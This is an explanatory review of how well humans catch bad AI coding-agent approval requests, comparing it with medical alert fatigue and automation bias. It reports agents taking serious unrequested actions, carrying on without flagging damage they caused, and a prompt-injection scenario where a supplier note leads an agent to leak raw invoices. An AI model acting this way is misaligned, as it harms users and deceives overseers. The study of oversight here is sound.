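Mistakes in real work have consequences, but nobody knows how many bad requests reviewers faced. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database.

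Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Manual approval therefore seems to fail to prevent some serious damage even when people work on their own projects. However, some of the actions may have run without a prompt, since many users keep rules that allow whole classes of commands.

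The comparison between the two rates is weaker evidence, because both are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 sessions with manual approval and 3,000 of 100,000 with the automated check, serious harm would occur in 63 of the manual sessions and 72 of the automated ones, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Anthropic doesn't report what share of each kind it flagged.

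Users also chose between the two modes themselves at the time. In March, Anthropic had warned that the check was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, more of the production work, where a mistake could do more damage, took place under manual approval.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports of damage or possible damage involving 13 coding tools, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most come from GitHub, where users report software faults, and the others come from social media, product forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. In 158 of the reports, somebody suffered confirmed harm. The other 132 describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that nobody had yet shown to cause damage.

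Of the 105 reports in which weak user review played a part, 74 involved automatic approval alone, 25 involved an uninformative prompt alone, and 6 involved both. So in most of these cases, the agent never gave the user a request to judge. If users had switched prompts off because there were too many, the approval system still failed, but better wording would not have helped people who saw no prompt.

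The paper gives an example of a hard-to-read approval prompt. A user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in one file. The prompt shows a chain of shell commands that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, makes the replacement and searches for the result. A developer could work out what the commands do, but probably not as fast as people answer these prompts.

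Nobody can calculate a catch rate from these reports, because when a reviewer refuses a bad request, there is usually no damage to report. The reports are more informative about the harm that can follow when a reviewer misses one. The loss was permanent in 40% of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where they could tell how it reacted, so a reviewer who misses a bad request can't rely on the agent to point out the damage.

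### Expecting an attack

Fresh reviewers may miss so much because they aren't looking for an attack. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players were warned that some of a coding agent's commands would be malicious, then approved or refused them against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats. Across 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, nearly five times the rate among Anthropic's testers.

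The difference in base rates could account for much of that gap. In the bell-curve model from the previous section, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy catches 15% of bad requests when they make up 1.7% of the total and 75% when they make up 34%. The resemblance to the observed 13.6% and 66% is partly luck, because the distance between the curves was only an illustration and a game differs from a coding job in many ways. Still, two groups who are equally good at recognizing danger can differ this much in the share of bad requests they catch.

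Players also blocked many safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players refused a routine command to clear out old build files 45% of the time. A developer who refused safe commands this often at work would soon find the agent useless. Another 7% of players approved every prompt, even though the aim of the game was to spot bad ones.

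Catch rates depended heavily on what the threat looked like. Players missed about 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete everything on the disk, but 35% of commands that went beyond the task, such as one to read stored passwords. They did worst on a command to run a script called "analyze", which 65% of players approved. The script sent data to an outside server, and the game showed the script's contents in the agent's log, just above the prompt.

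The game also provides weak evidence of fatigue. Players improved over the first few commands, but their miss rate rose again toward the end. They were running out of time by then, so haste could explain the rise equally well.

### What reviewers can see on the screen

Players of the game could find the evidence by checking the log, but a typical approval prompt leaves it out. Hossain and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving 80 volunteers one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them bad.

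One of their scenarios shows why reading the request may not be enough to catch a problem. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the request is bad only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

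| What the screen showed | Bad requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% |
| The exact details of the action as well | 57% | 10% |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% |
| The same facts, with related steps linked and their combined effect stated | 76% | 14% |

Twelve requests are too few to cause much fatigue, but volunteers given the short description approved more than half of the bad ones. More evidence made people more willing to refuse any request, but it also made them better at telling bad requests from good ones. In signal detection theory, this ability is the distance between two bell curves, which grew from about 1.3 standard deviations with the short description to about 1.8 with the linked steps.

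Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of arranging them better is uncertain, because with 20 people per screen the results are consistent with anything from a large improvement to a slight worsening. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several earlier steps, both with the linked screen and with the plain log.

Even with the best of these screens, reviewers missed about a quarter of bad requests. Half of the requests were bad, which favored the reviewers, and Hossain and colleagues warn that professionals who rarely see a violation may behave differently. If the rarity effect applies here too, those professionals would catch a smaller share of bad requests.

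### Confidence and self-reports

Reviewers may not realize how much they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The researchers had explained that code could pass the tests and still be wrong. Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

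Checking finished code takes minutes, while reviewing an approval request takes seconds, so these figures don't apply directly to approvals. They do show that people miss errors even without a long run of prompts. Participants improved during the session, fixing 28% of the hidden errors in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three. Between the two rounds, they saw how their earlier solutions had turned out, which may have helped, though practice could also explain the improvement. People reviewing approval requests seldom get such feedback.

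A visible failure seems to have made participants more attentive only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task in which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, but if the effect is real, an occasional visible failure won't keep a reviewer alert through a day of mostly harmless requests.

Advanced programmers also fixed more of the hidden errors than beginners did, 57% compared with 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents didn't predict success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time probably went into the repair.

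Developers rate their own reviewing fairly favorably. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about half said they read permission requests carefully, and 70% said they pay close attention to permissions. These answers are compatible with a low catch rate, because someone can read every word of a request to run "analyze" and still approve it. But people may also overrate themselves, as Dissanayake's participants did. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so the survey probably attracted developers with stronger opinions about permissions than most.

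The 18 interviews suggest that fatigue is only one of several reasons for not reading a request. One developer called reading and approving each request "exhausting". Another worried about permissions at first but said "I stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike, which sounds more like habituation. A third described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing, and a deadline can make even a rested person careless.

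Most of those surveyed said they check riskier requests more closely. About 77% do so when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% when the request is unexpected. Herley's cost calculation supports roughly this approach. It works only if reviewers can recognize risky requests at a glance, which is difficult when an action looks ordinary but goes beyond the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a simulation with 113 participants, people explicitly approved most of the overreach.

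The game's results fit the idea that people ration their attention this way. Players caught most of the obviously destructive commands but missed the script with a dull name. The developer with 120 requests might stop at the change to the live database because she already treats database changes as risky. She could more easily miss the message containing the customer list, since it looks much like the two other messages she approved that day.

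## What has medicine learned from alerts that clinicians ignore?

Hospital software has interrupted doctors with warnings since at least 2000, and doctors dismiss most of them. Research on these warnings is much older than research on AI agents. It also includes studies in which experts reviewed individual decisions and judged which were mistakes. Most studies of agents have no such review.

### What an override is

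When a doctor enters a prescription into a hospital's computer, software checks it against the patient's record and a set of rules. If she orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, a pop-up warns her before the order goes through. Other rules cover drugs that interact, doses that are too high, drugs the patient already takes, and drugs that are risky for old people or people with weak kidneys. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, defines accepting an alert as changing or canceling the order so that the warning no longer applies, and overriding it as going ahead with the order unchanged.

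When a doctor overrides an alert, her plan goes ahead, just as an agent's plan goes ahead when a reviewer approves its request. A hospital's override rate therefore corresponds to the rate at which reviewers approve an agent's requests, and an accepted alert corresponds to a refused request. One difference is that the doctor is defending her own plan, while the reviewer is judging the agent's.

Clinicians override alerts at high rates nearly everywhere. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2% in 23 studies. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) calculated a pooled rate of 79.8% for warnings about drug interactions. Only five of the 44 studies in that review looked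 at clinical outcomes.

These rates can overstate how often doctors ignore advice, because a doctor may dismiss an alert about a high dose, then look the drug up and reduce the dose an hour later. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found three studies that measured acceptance both from clicks and from later changes in the patient's chart. Counting the later changes raised acceptance from 26% to 41% in one study, from 40% to 66% in another and from 18% to 47% in the third. Some doctors would have made those changes without an alert, so the true effect probably lies between the two figures in each study.

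The reasons doctors enter when they override an alert are less reassuring. "Will monitor" is among the most common, but Slight and colleagues (cited in Hussain et al.) found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where a doctor chose it.

### Justified and unjustified overrides

An override is justified if the clinician had a good reason to go ahead. For example, the patient may have taken the drug for years without trouble, or the allergy in the record may be wrong. To judge whether overrides were justified, researchers ask pharmacists or physicians to read patients' charts and compare each override with written criteria. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the experts usually agreed with one another, but the share of overrides they considered justified ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies.

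Much of that spread depends on the type of alert. Nanji and colleagues (2018) examined three years of alerts at one hospital, where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000. Nearly all overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug warnings were justified, but most overrides of warnings about a patient's age or kidneys were not, according to a US government health agency's summary, *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (AHRQ PSNet, 2019).

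The first two columns of figures below come from Nanji's study, as Poly and colleagues report it. The other two follow by arithmetic.

| Type of warning | Override rate | Share of overrides that were justified | Unjustified overrides per 100 alerts | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 81.9% | 96.5% | 2.9 | 86% |
| Drug interaction | 68.2% | 62.0% | 25.9 | 55% |
| Duplicate drug | 51.9% | 98.0% | 1.0 | 98% |

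Clinicians overrode allergy warnings more often than interaction warnings, but they made about nine times as many unjustified overrides of interaction warnings. A hospital that looked only at override rates would try to fix the allergy warnings instead.

In the last column, a warning is correct if the clinician should have changed the order. Per 100 interaction warnings, clinicians accepted 31.8 and wrongly overrode 25.9, so they caught at most 31.8 of 57.7 problems, or 55%. The figure is lower if some of the accepted warnings were false alarms. Even an upper limit is more informative than an approval rate alone, but Anthropic reports no comparable review of a sample of approvals for Claude Code. Nanji's figures come from one hospital's old, self-built system, so they may not apply elsewhere. Other hospitals and software companies could still use the same method.

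Unjustified overrides also do more harm. Poly and colleagues summarize an intensive-care study by Wong and colleagues, which found 16.5 actual and potential drug injuries per 100 unjustified overrides and 2.74 per 100 justified ones. Unjustified overrides were also associated with intensive-care stays about two days longer, though this may be because the sickest patients both stay longer and need riskier prescriptions.

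Patients can be injured even when a clinician is right to override an alert. If four in five overrides are justified, Wong's rates imply about 5.5 injuries per 100 overrides: 3.3 follow the 20 unjustified overrides and 2.2 follow the 80 justified ones. Perfect judgment would not prevent those 2.2 injuries. Similarly, a reviewer can approve an agent's request that looks right on all the available evidence, and data can still be lost, so backups matter even when the reviewer is careful.

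### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often?

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for ignored alerts. One is overload, in which clinicians are too busy to sort the useful alerts from the useless ones. The other is desensitization, in which people respond less to an alert the longer it has been in use, much as one would expect from habituation.

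The study covered 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centers in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine or order a diabetes test, and 326,000 warnings about allergies and drug interactions. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the warnings.

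For reminders, two things mattered:

- With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one.
- With each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats, they were 10% less likely to accept a reminder. A repeat is an alert that the same clinician has already received for the same patient in the same year. For the typical clinician, repeats made up 26% of reminders and 32% of drug warnings.

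Clinicians who saw more patients, or had more visits in a year, accepted reminders about as often as the others. Those with sicker patients accepted fewer, but after the researchers adjusted for other factors, this difference could have been due to chance. The results for drug warnings were similar but less certain, because clinicians already accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further. Nurse practitioners accepted drug warnings about four times as often as physicians did, but the rates were only 0.9% and 0.2%.

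If the 30% figure reflects cause and effect, adding reminders soon reduces the number that a clinician accepts. With n reminders per visit, the number accepted is proportional to n × 0.7ⁿ, which peaks at about three reminders. A clinician would accept about 30% fewer with six reminders than with three. But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not change anyone's alerts, so those who got more reminders may have had patients for whom the reminders were less suitable.

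Clinicians who had overridden a drug warning overrode later repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% for those who had accepted it the first time. Most repeats seem to have concerned decisions clinicians had already made, so software that saved the first answer would have spared them a click and changed almost nothing else. For the same reason, the repeats offered almost no protection when the first override was a mistake.

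Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitization, but only six new reminders had been in use long enough to follow over time, among 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. The clinicians were also getting thousands of similar reminders a year, so a new one in the same format may not have seemed new. In an earlier study that they cite, clinicians' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The New York data therefore don't overturn the evidence for habituation from the three-week experiment with app permissions.

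*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 4,120 warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys. Forty of the 584 prescribers had each triggered more than 20 warnings, and they overrode 90.5% of them. The other prescribers overrode an average of 70%. Frequent warnings may have made these 40 more likely to override them. But overriding could instead have caused the high number of warnings, because a doctor who keeps prescribing a drug despite the warning will see the warning more often.

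The timing of alerts may matter as well as their number. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Other staff reported no fatigue, because they had stopped relying on the alerts. Asking an agent's reviewers whether they feel tired of prompts could similarly miss those who have stopped reading them.

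### What happened when hospitals changed their alerts

Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio had nearly 170 kinds of pop-up alert for doctors and other prescribers, but 25 of them accounted for 90% of the alerts shown. *Reducing Interruptive Alert Burden Using Quality Improvement Methodology* (Chaparro et al., 2020) describes how a small team worked on those 25 and cut the weekly total from 7,250 alerts to 4,400.

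Many of the alerts were poorly targeted. Some went to radiologists and pathologists because the system listed them as physicians, although they couldn't do what the alerts recommended. One alert had appeared several hundred times for a single patient because no nurse had filled in the form that would stop it. The team corrected such errors, rewrote the alerts in plainer language and required anyone who wanted a new pop-up to justify it.

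The project's main result is a count, and the team did not measure whether patients fared better or worse. It did check two side effects. After the team switched off a reminder to review patients' tobacco use, staff reviewed it as often as before, so the reminder had apparently made no difference. After the team restricted a reminder to sign admission orders, the share of orders signed within 24 hours fell slightly, so that reminder may have helped.

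Another hospital reports an even larger cut. According to the Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026), staff time spent on alerts fell from 143 to 65 hours a month. The hospital also changed an alert about patients who were getting worse, because clinicians usually noticed the decline before the system flagged it. It says it found "no evidence of delayed escalation", but this is the hospital's own account of the project, and it gives no figures for that claim.

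A higher acceptance rate after a hospital cuts its alerts doesn't prove that clinicians are paying more attention. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* lists a hospital that suppressed its medium-severity interaction warnings, after which acceptance rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. If clinicians accept 21 of every 1,000 warnings and the hospital removes 460 that they would have overridden, they then accept 21 of 540, or 3.9%, without treating any remaining warning differently. A standing grant would likewise raise the refusal rate for an agent's requests by removing ones that people would have approved, and a vendor could mistake that increase for better review.

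Ranking alerts by severity has mixed support. The same review lists three studies in which clinicians accepted more interaction warnings when the system ranked them. All three measured acceptance, not patient outcomes. In the largest, with 50,788 alerts, clinicians were more likely to accept the severe warnings, but they might have recognized the severe cases without a label. The other two compared acceptance before and after a change that involved more than ranking. One hospital also began interrupting clinicians with its warnings, and the other also tailored its alerts and redesigned how they looked.

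Hussain and colleagues compared designs across hospitals and found no clear benefit from ranking alerts, adding shortcuts for common corrections, or making doctors give a reason for overriding. Sending certain alerts to a pharmacist, who then advised the doctor, was the only change that appeared to help. In the 22 studies that checked patients' charts, doctors accepted 38.67% of the advice from pop-ups that interrupted them and 61.57% of the advice that reached them in other ways, mostly through pharmacists.

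Only seven of those studies used an alternative to pop-ups, and they dealt with different drugs in different hospitals. Pharmacists may also have passed on only the best advice, which would raise the acceptance rate without showing whether they had wrongly held back important warnings. Hussain and colleagues measured acceptance, and they note that few studies reported both acceptance and patient outcomes.

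Alarms on bedside monitors pose a similar problem, and most of the reported success is again measured by counting alarms. Patient Safety Solutions' *Reducing Alarms on a Pediatric Unit* (2024) describes a unit at Texas Children's Hospital that cut its alarms from about 178 to 97 per bed per day over ten years. This drop doesn't show whether nurses respond better to the alarms that remain.

*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes a project with a better safeguard. The project aimed to halve the number of low-priority oxygen alarms that stopped by themselves, from 14 to 7 per patient per hour. It also tracked how long the babies' oxygen levels stayed in the target range, to check whether fewer alarms meant worse care. An employer that reduces an agent's approval requests could similarly track how often it has to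 restore files or undo database changes.

Some alerts do change what doctors prescribe. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes a pop-up for patients with bacterial sinusitis. The researchers first ran it silently, recording when it would have appeared. After they switched it on, the share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, and clinicians took a median of seven seconds to respond. The study mainly measured prescriptions rather than recovery, and most patients still did not receive the best treatment. The alert appeared while the doctor was choosing a treatment and concerned a choice that was usually wrong, and few approval requests from an agent have either advantage.

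### Is it really fatigue?

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for these problems, but researchers rarely define it in a way that can be measured. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a measurable definition, which used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. Only three of the 22 reported whether overrides were appropriate.

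The way fatigue is defined weakens much of the evidence that hospitals have reduced it. If fatigue means having many alerts, deleting some of them counts as reducing it, even if clinicians still ignore the rest. A doctor who correctly dismisses a hundred false alarms counts as badly fatigued if the measure is a high override rate.

Ray and colleagues also point out that fatigue should affect all kinds of alert similarly. If clinicians wrongly override one kind far more often than others, they may be misjudging that risk, and a clearer explanation could help more than fewer alerts. The hospital in Nanji's study fits this pattern, since unjustified overrides were common for interaction warnings and rare for allergy warnings.

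One proposal defines alert fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure yet, but it would separate fatigue from mistakes people made from the start, like the early misses in Anthropic's planted test.

### What carries over to approval requests

The biggest difference between an alert and an approval request is that a clinician still decides how to treat the patient after an alert is removed. This is probably why staff kept reviewing tobacco use after the reminder disappeared. When a developer no longer sees an approval request, the agent's decision stands unless another safeguard stops it. The fact that hospitals have removed alerts safely is therefore weak evidence that a company can safely remove approval requests.

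A pharmacist or nurse may also catch a bad order after the doctor overrides the warning, whereas an agent typically runs a command as soon as the reviewer approves it. The doctor has usually examined the patient and chosen the drug herself, so she often has information that the software lacks. The agent's reviewer may have less information than the agent about the purpose of a command. A high override rate among doctors is therefore easier to excuse than a high approval rate among reviewers.

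A prescribing alert appears because a rule has found a possible problem with a particular patient and drug, while many approval requests appear only because the agent wants to use a certain kind of tool. Bad cases are therefore probably rarer among approval requests. If doctors override four in five warnings that have at least some specific basis, reviewers are unlikely to read requests that have none.

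Approval requests, like clinical alerts, do seem to be concentrated in a few types. Most of the developer's requests are file edits, so changing how that one type is handled could spare her many interruptions. Nationwide Children's likewise gained most from working on its 25 most common alerts. The finding about repeats is also useful, but only when the request is really the same. Two warnings about the same drug for the same patient usually raise the same question, but two requests to run the project's tests may not, because the agent could have changed the test files in the meantime.

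Companies could also copy the way hospitals review overrides. Before the developer's employer stops asking her about file edits, it could have an experienced colleague examine a sample of the edits she approved and count the bad ones. The sample would have to be large. If the colleague found no bad edits among 300, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence). To show that fewer than one edit in 500 is bad, the colleague would have to examine about 1,500 without finding a bad one. At 80 edits a day, the agent would take nearly 19 days to make that many.

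## Do people defer to a machine even when they are not tired?

In experiments, students, pilots and doctors have often accepted a machine's wrong choice, even when they were not tired and knew that it made mistakes. This is compatible with doctors dismissing four in five warnings about drug interactions, because a doctor who dismisses a warning is defending their own choice.

### Two errors, and complacency

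Automation bias causes two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, someone follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Suppose the developer's approval screen marks risky requests in red. She makes an omission error if she approves the message containing the customer list because it has no red mark. She makes a commission error if she approves a database change because the agent says it affects only the test copy, even though the command names the live database.

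Complacency is a related problem in which people monitor a machine less closely because other tasks compete for their attention. A developer who writes code in another window while her agent runs may never see the command. But someone with nothing else to do can read the whole command and still accept the agent's description of it.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed both problems to how people allocate their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). They concluded that both problems affect experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

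### The same task with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Over about 67 minutes, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could err but that the map and gauges were always right.

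| Events | Correct responses without the aid | Correct responses with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 12 that the aid got wrong | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 events. Both groups worked for the same length of time, so tiredness alone can't explain the difference. But the joystick needed constant attention, so complacency probably contributed.

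The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt it took over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. A developer can therefore be skeptical of her agent in general and still fail to check a particular request.

The aid helped overall because it was usually right. It increased correct responses by about 0.13 for each event it handled well and reduced them by about 0.52 for each one it got wrong. At those rates, it would have stopped helping overall once it got about 20% of events wrong.

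### Experts and novices

Professionals also follow wrong advice, though they have more at stake than students in a simulator. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of automated advice, most of them about software that supports clinical decisions. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that they found wrong advice led to commission errors, and that how the software presented the advice and how much effort it took to verify both mattered.

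In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Correct suggestions may have raised the 80% and 82% figures, so the gaps don't show how much wrong suggestions lowered accuracy compared with working alone.

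*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes readings made without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. The study had only nine readers, so it can't show that experts are immune to this bias. Inexperienced doctors may also gain the most from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists.

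A person who agrees with a wrong machine isn't necessarily deferring to it, since they may have been wrong without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 readings. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's in 93 of them, but in 81 of those 93 the pathologist had already been wrong without the AI. Only the other 12 had changed from a right answer to a wrong one. A developer who approves a bad request may likewise have misjudged it on her own, in which case hiding the agent's explanation wouldn't help.

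The evidence is also weaker in realistic conditions. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. Developers reviewing their own projects are closer to these experts, although many review requests for work they didn't do themselves.

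### Wrong advice from language models

Recent randomized trials have studied professionals using language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

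These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Half of the cases contained errors, so if the whole gap came from those cases, it was about 28 points on each. About 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The comparison group received correct advice, so part of the gap reflects the loss of good help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a better comparison from an earlier simulation, in which wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals below its unaided level.

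Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4's mistakes instead of planted ones in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each and varied how the model presented its diagnosis. The table shows how often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong. The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also wrong.

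| What the radiologist saw | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25–31% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 63–80% (the top-ranked one) |

The model erred on different cases in each format, and some radiologists would have made the same mistake without the model, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result gives designers of approval screens reason to be cautious. Mitchell and colleagues suggest offering reviewers several options at consequential moments instead of one proposal to accept or reject. If those options are ranked, the list could make the agent's first choice look better considered than it is.

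Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate overall, 12.2 points above those who worked without the model. They followed nearly a third of its wrong diagnoses but still benefited because it was right in 80% of cases. An agent's reviewer doesn't benefit in the same way, because she is there to catch the agent's mistakes, and approving its good actions adds nothing to safety.

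People may also fail to notice when advice has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed, so the ratings didn't show whether it had helped or misled them. Asking developers whether an agent's explanations help them probably wouldn't show whether they do, either.

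### What reduces deference, and what it costs

Telling people to check the machine seems to do little. In a second experiment, Skitka's team tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Ordering students to verify every instruction made no reliable difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 of six to 2.59, but not the number of unannounced events they missed. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent the bias, since the trained students still followed many of the wrong instructions.

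Students also did no better in pairs than alone. They followed 54% of wrong instructions on average, so if two people decided independently, both would follow a wrong instruction only 29% of the time. The second student had arithmetic to do as well, and people often put in less effort when they share a task. An employer that adds a second reviewer for risky requests should probably have each reviewer decide separately.

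Evidence that accountability makes people check automation more carefully is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly test scenarios and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Attaching a reviewer's name to each approval might therefore assign blame without improving the review. The pilots also tended to "remember" expected signals that had never appeared, so a reviewer's later account of what she saw may be unreliable.

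Asking people to form their own judgment first has better support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, though it doesn't eliminate it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples before seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched from a right judgment to a wrong one 38 times, or about 7%, and from wrong to right 29 times. The 560 include cases where the AI was correct, so when the AI was wrong, the experts gave in more than 7% of the time. Time pressure did not change how often they gave in, but it made their errors larger.

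Judging a case before seeing the machine's opinion appears to add little time to long decisions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American clinicians to see an AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. Those who judged first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 82% compared with 85%, but they scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored about as well as either group, so there was little bad advice to resist. The trial shows a drawback of judging first when the machine is usually right, but it wasn't designed to measure how well judging first protects against the machine's errors.

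Users may also dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, according to early evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite. A developer who finds a safeguard irritating can often turn it off by switching to a mode without prompts.

Another approach is to warn people about specific advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians. Half of ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9).

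The physicians may have become more critical, or they may have started deferring to the traffic light. If they deferred, the method is only as good as the models behind it, and a wrong green light could make matters worse. The same risk would apply to a developer whose screen showed a second model's rating beside each request.

### An approval request is a recommendation to say yes

An agent's request to run a command is also a recommendation to run it, so approving a bad command is usually a commission error. The agent's explanation adds to the pressure to approve, because the developer may judge the explanation instead of the command. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

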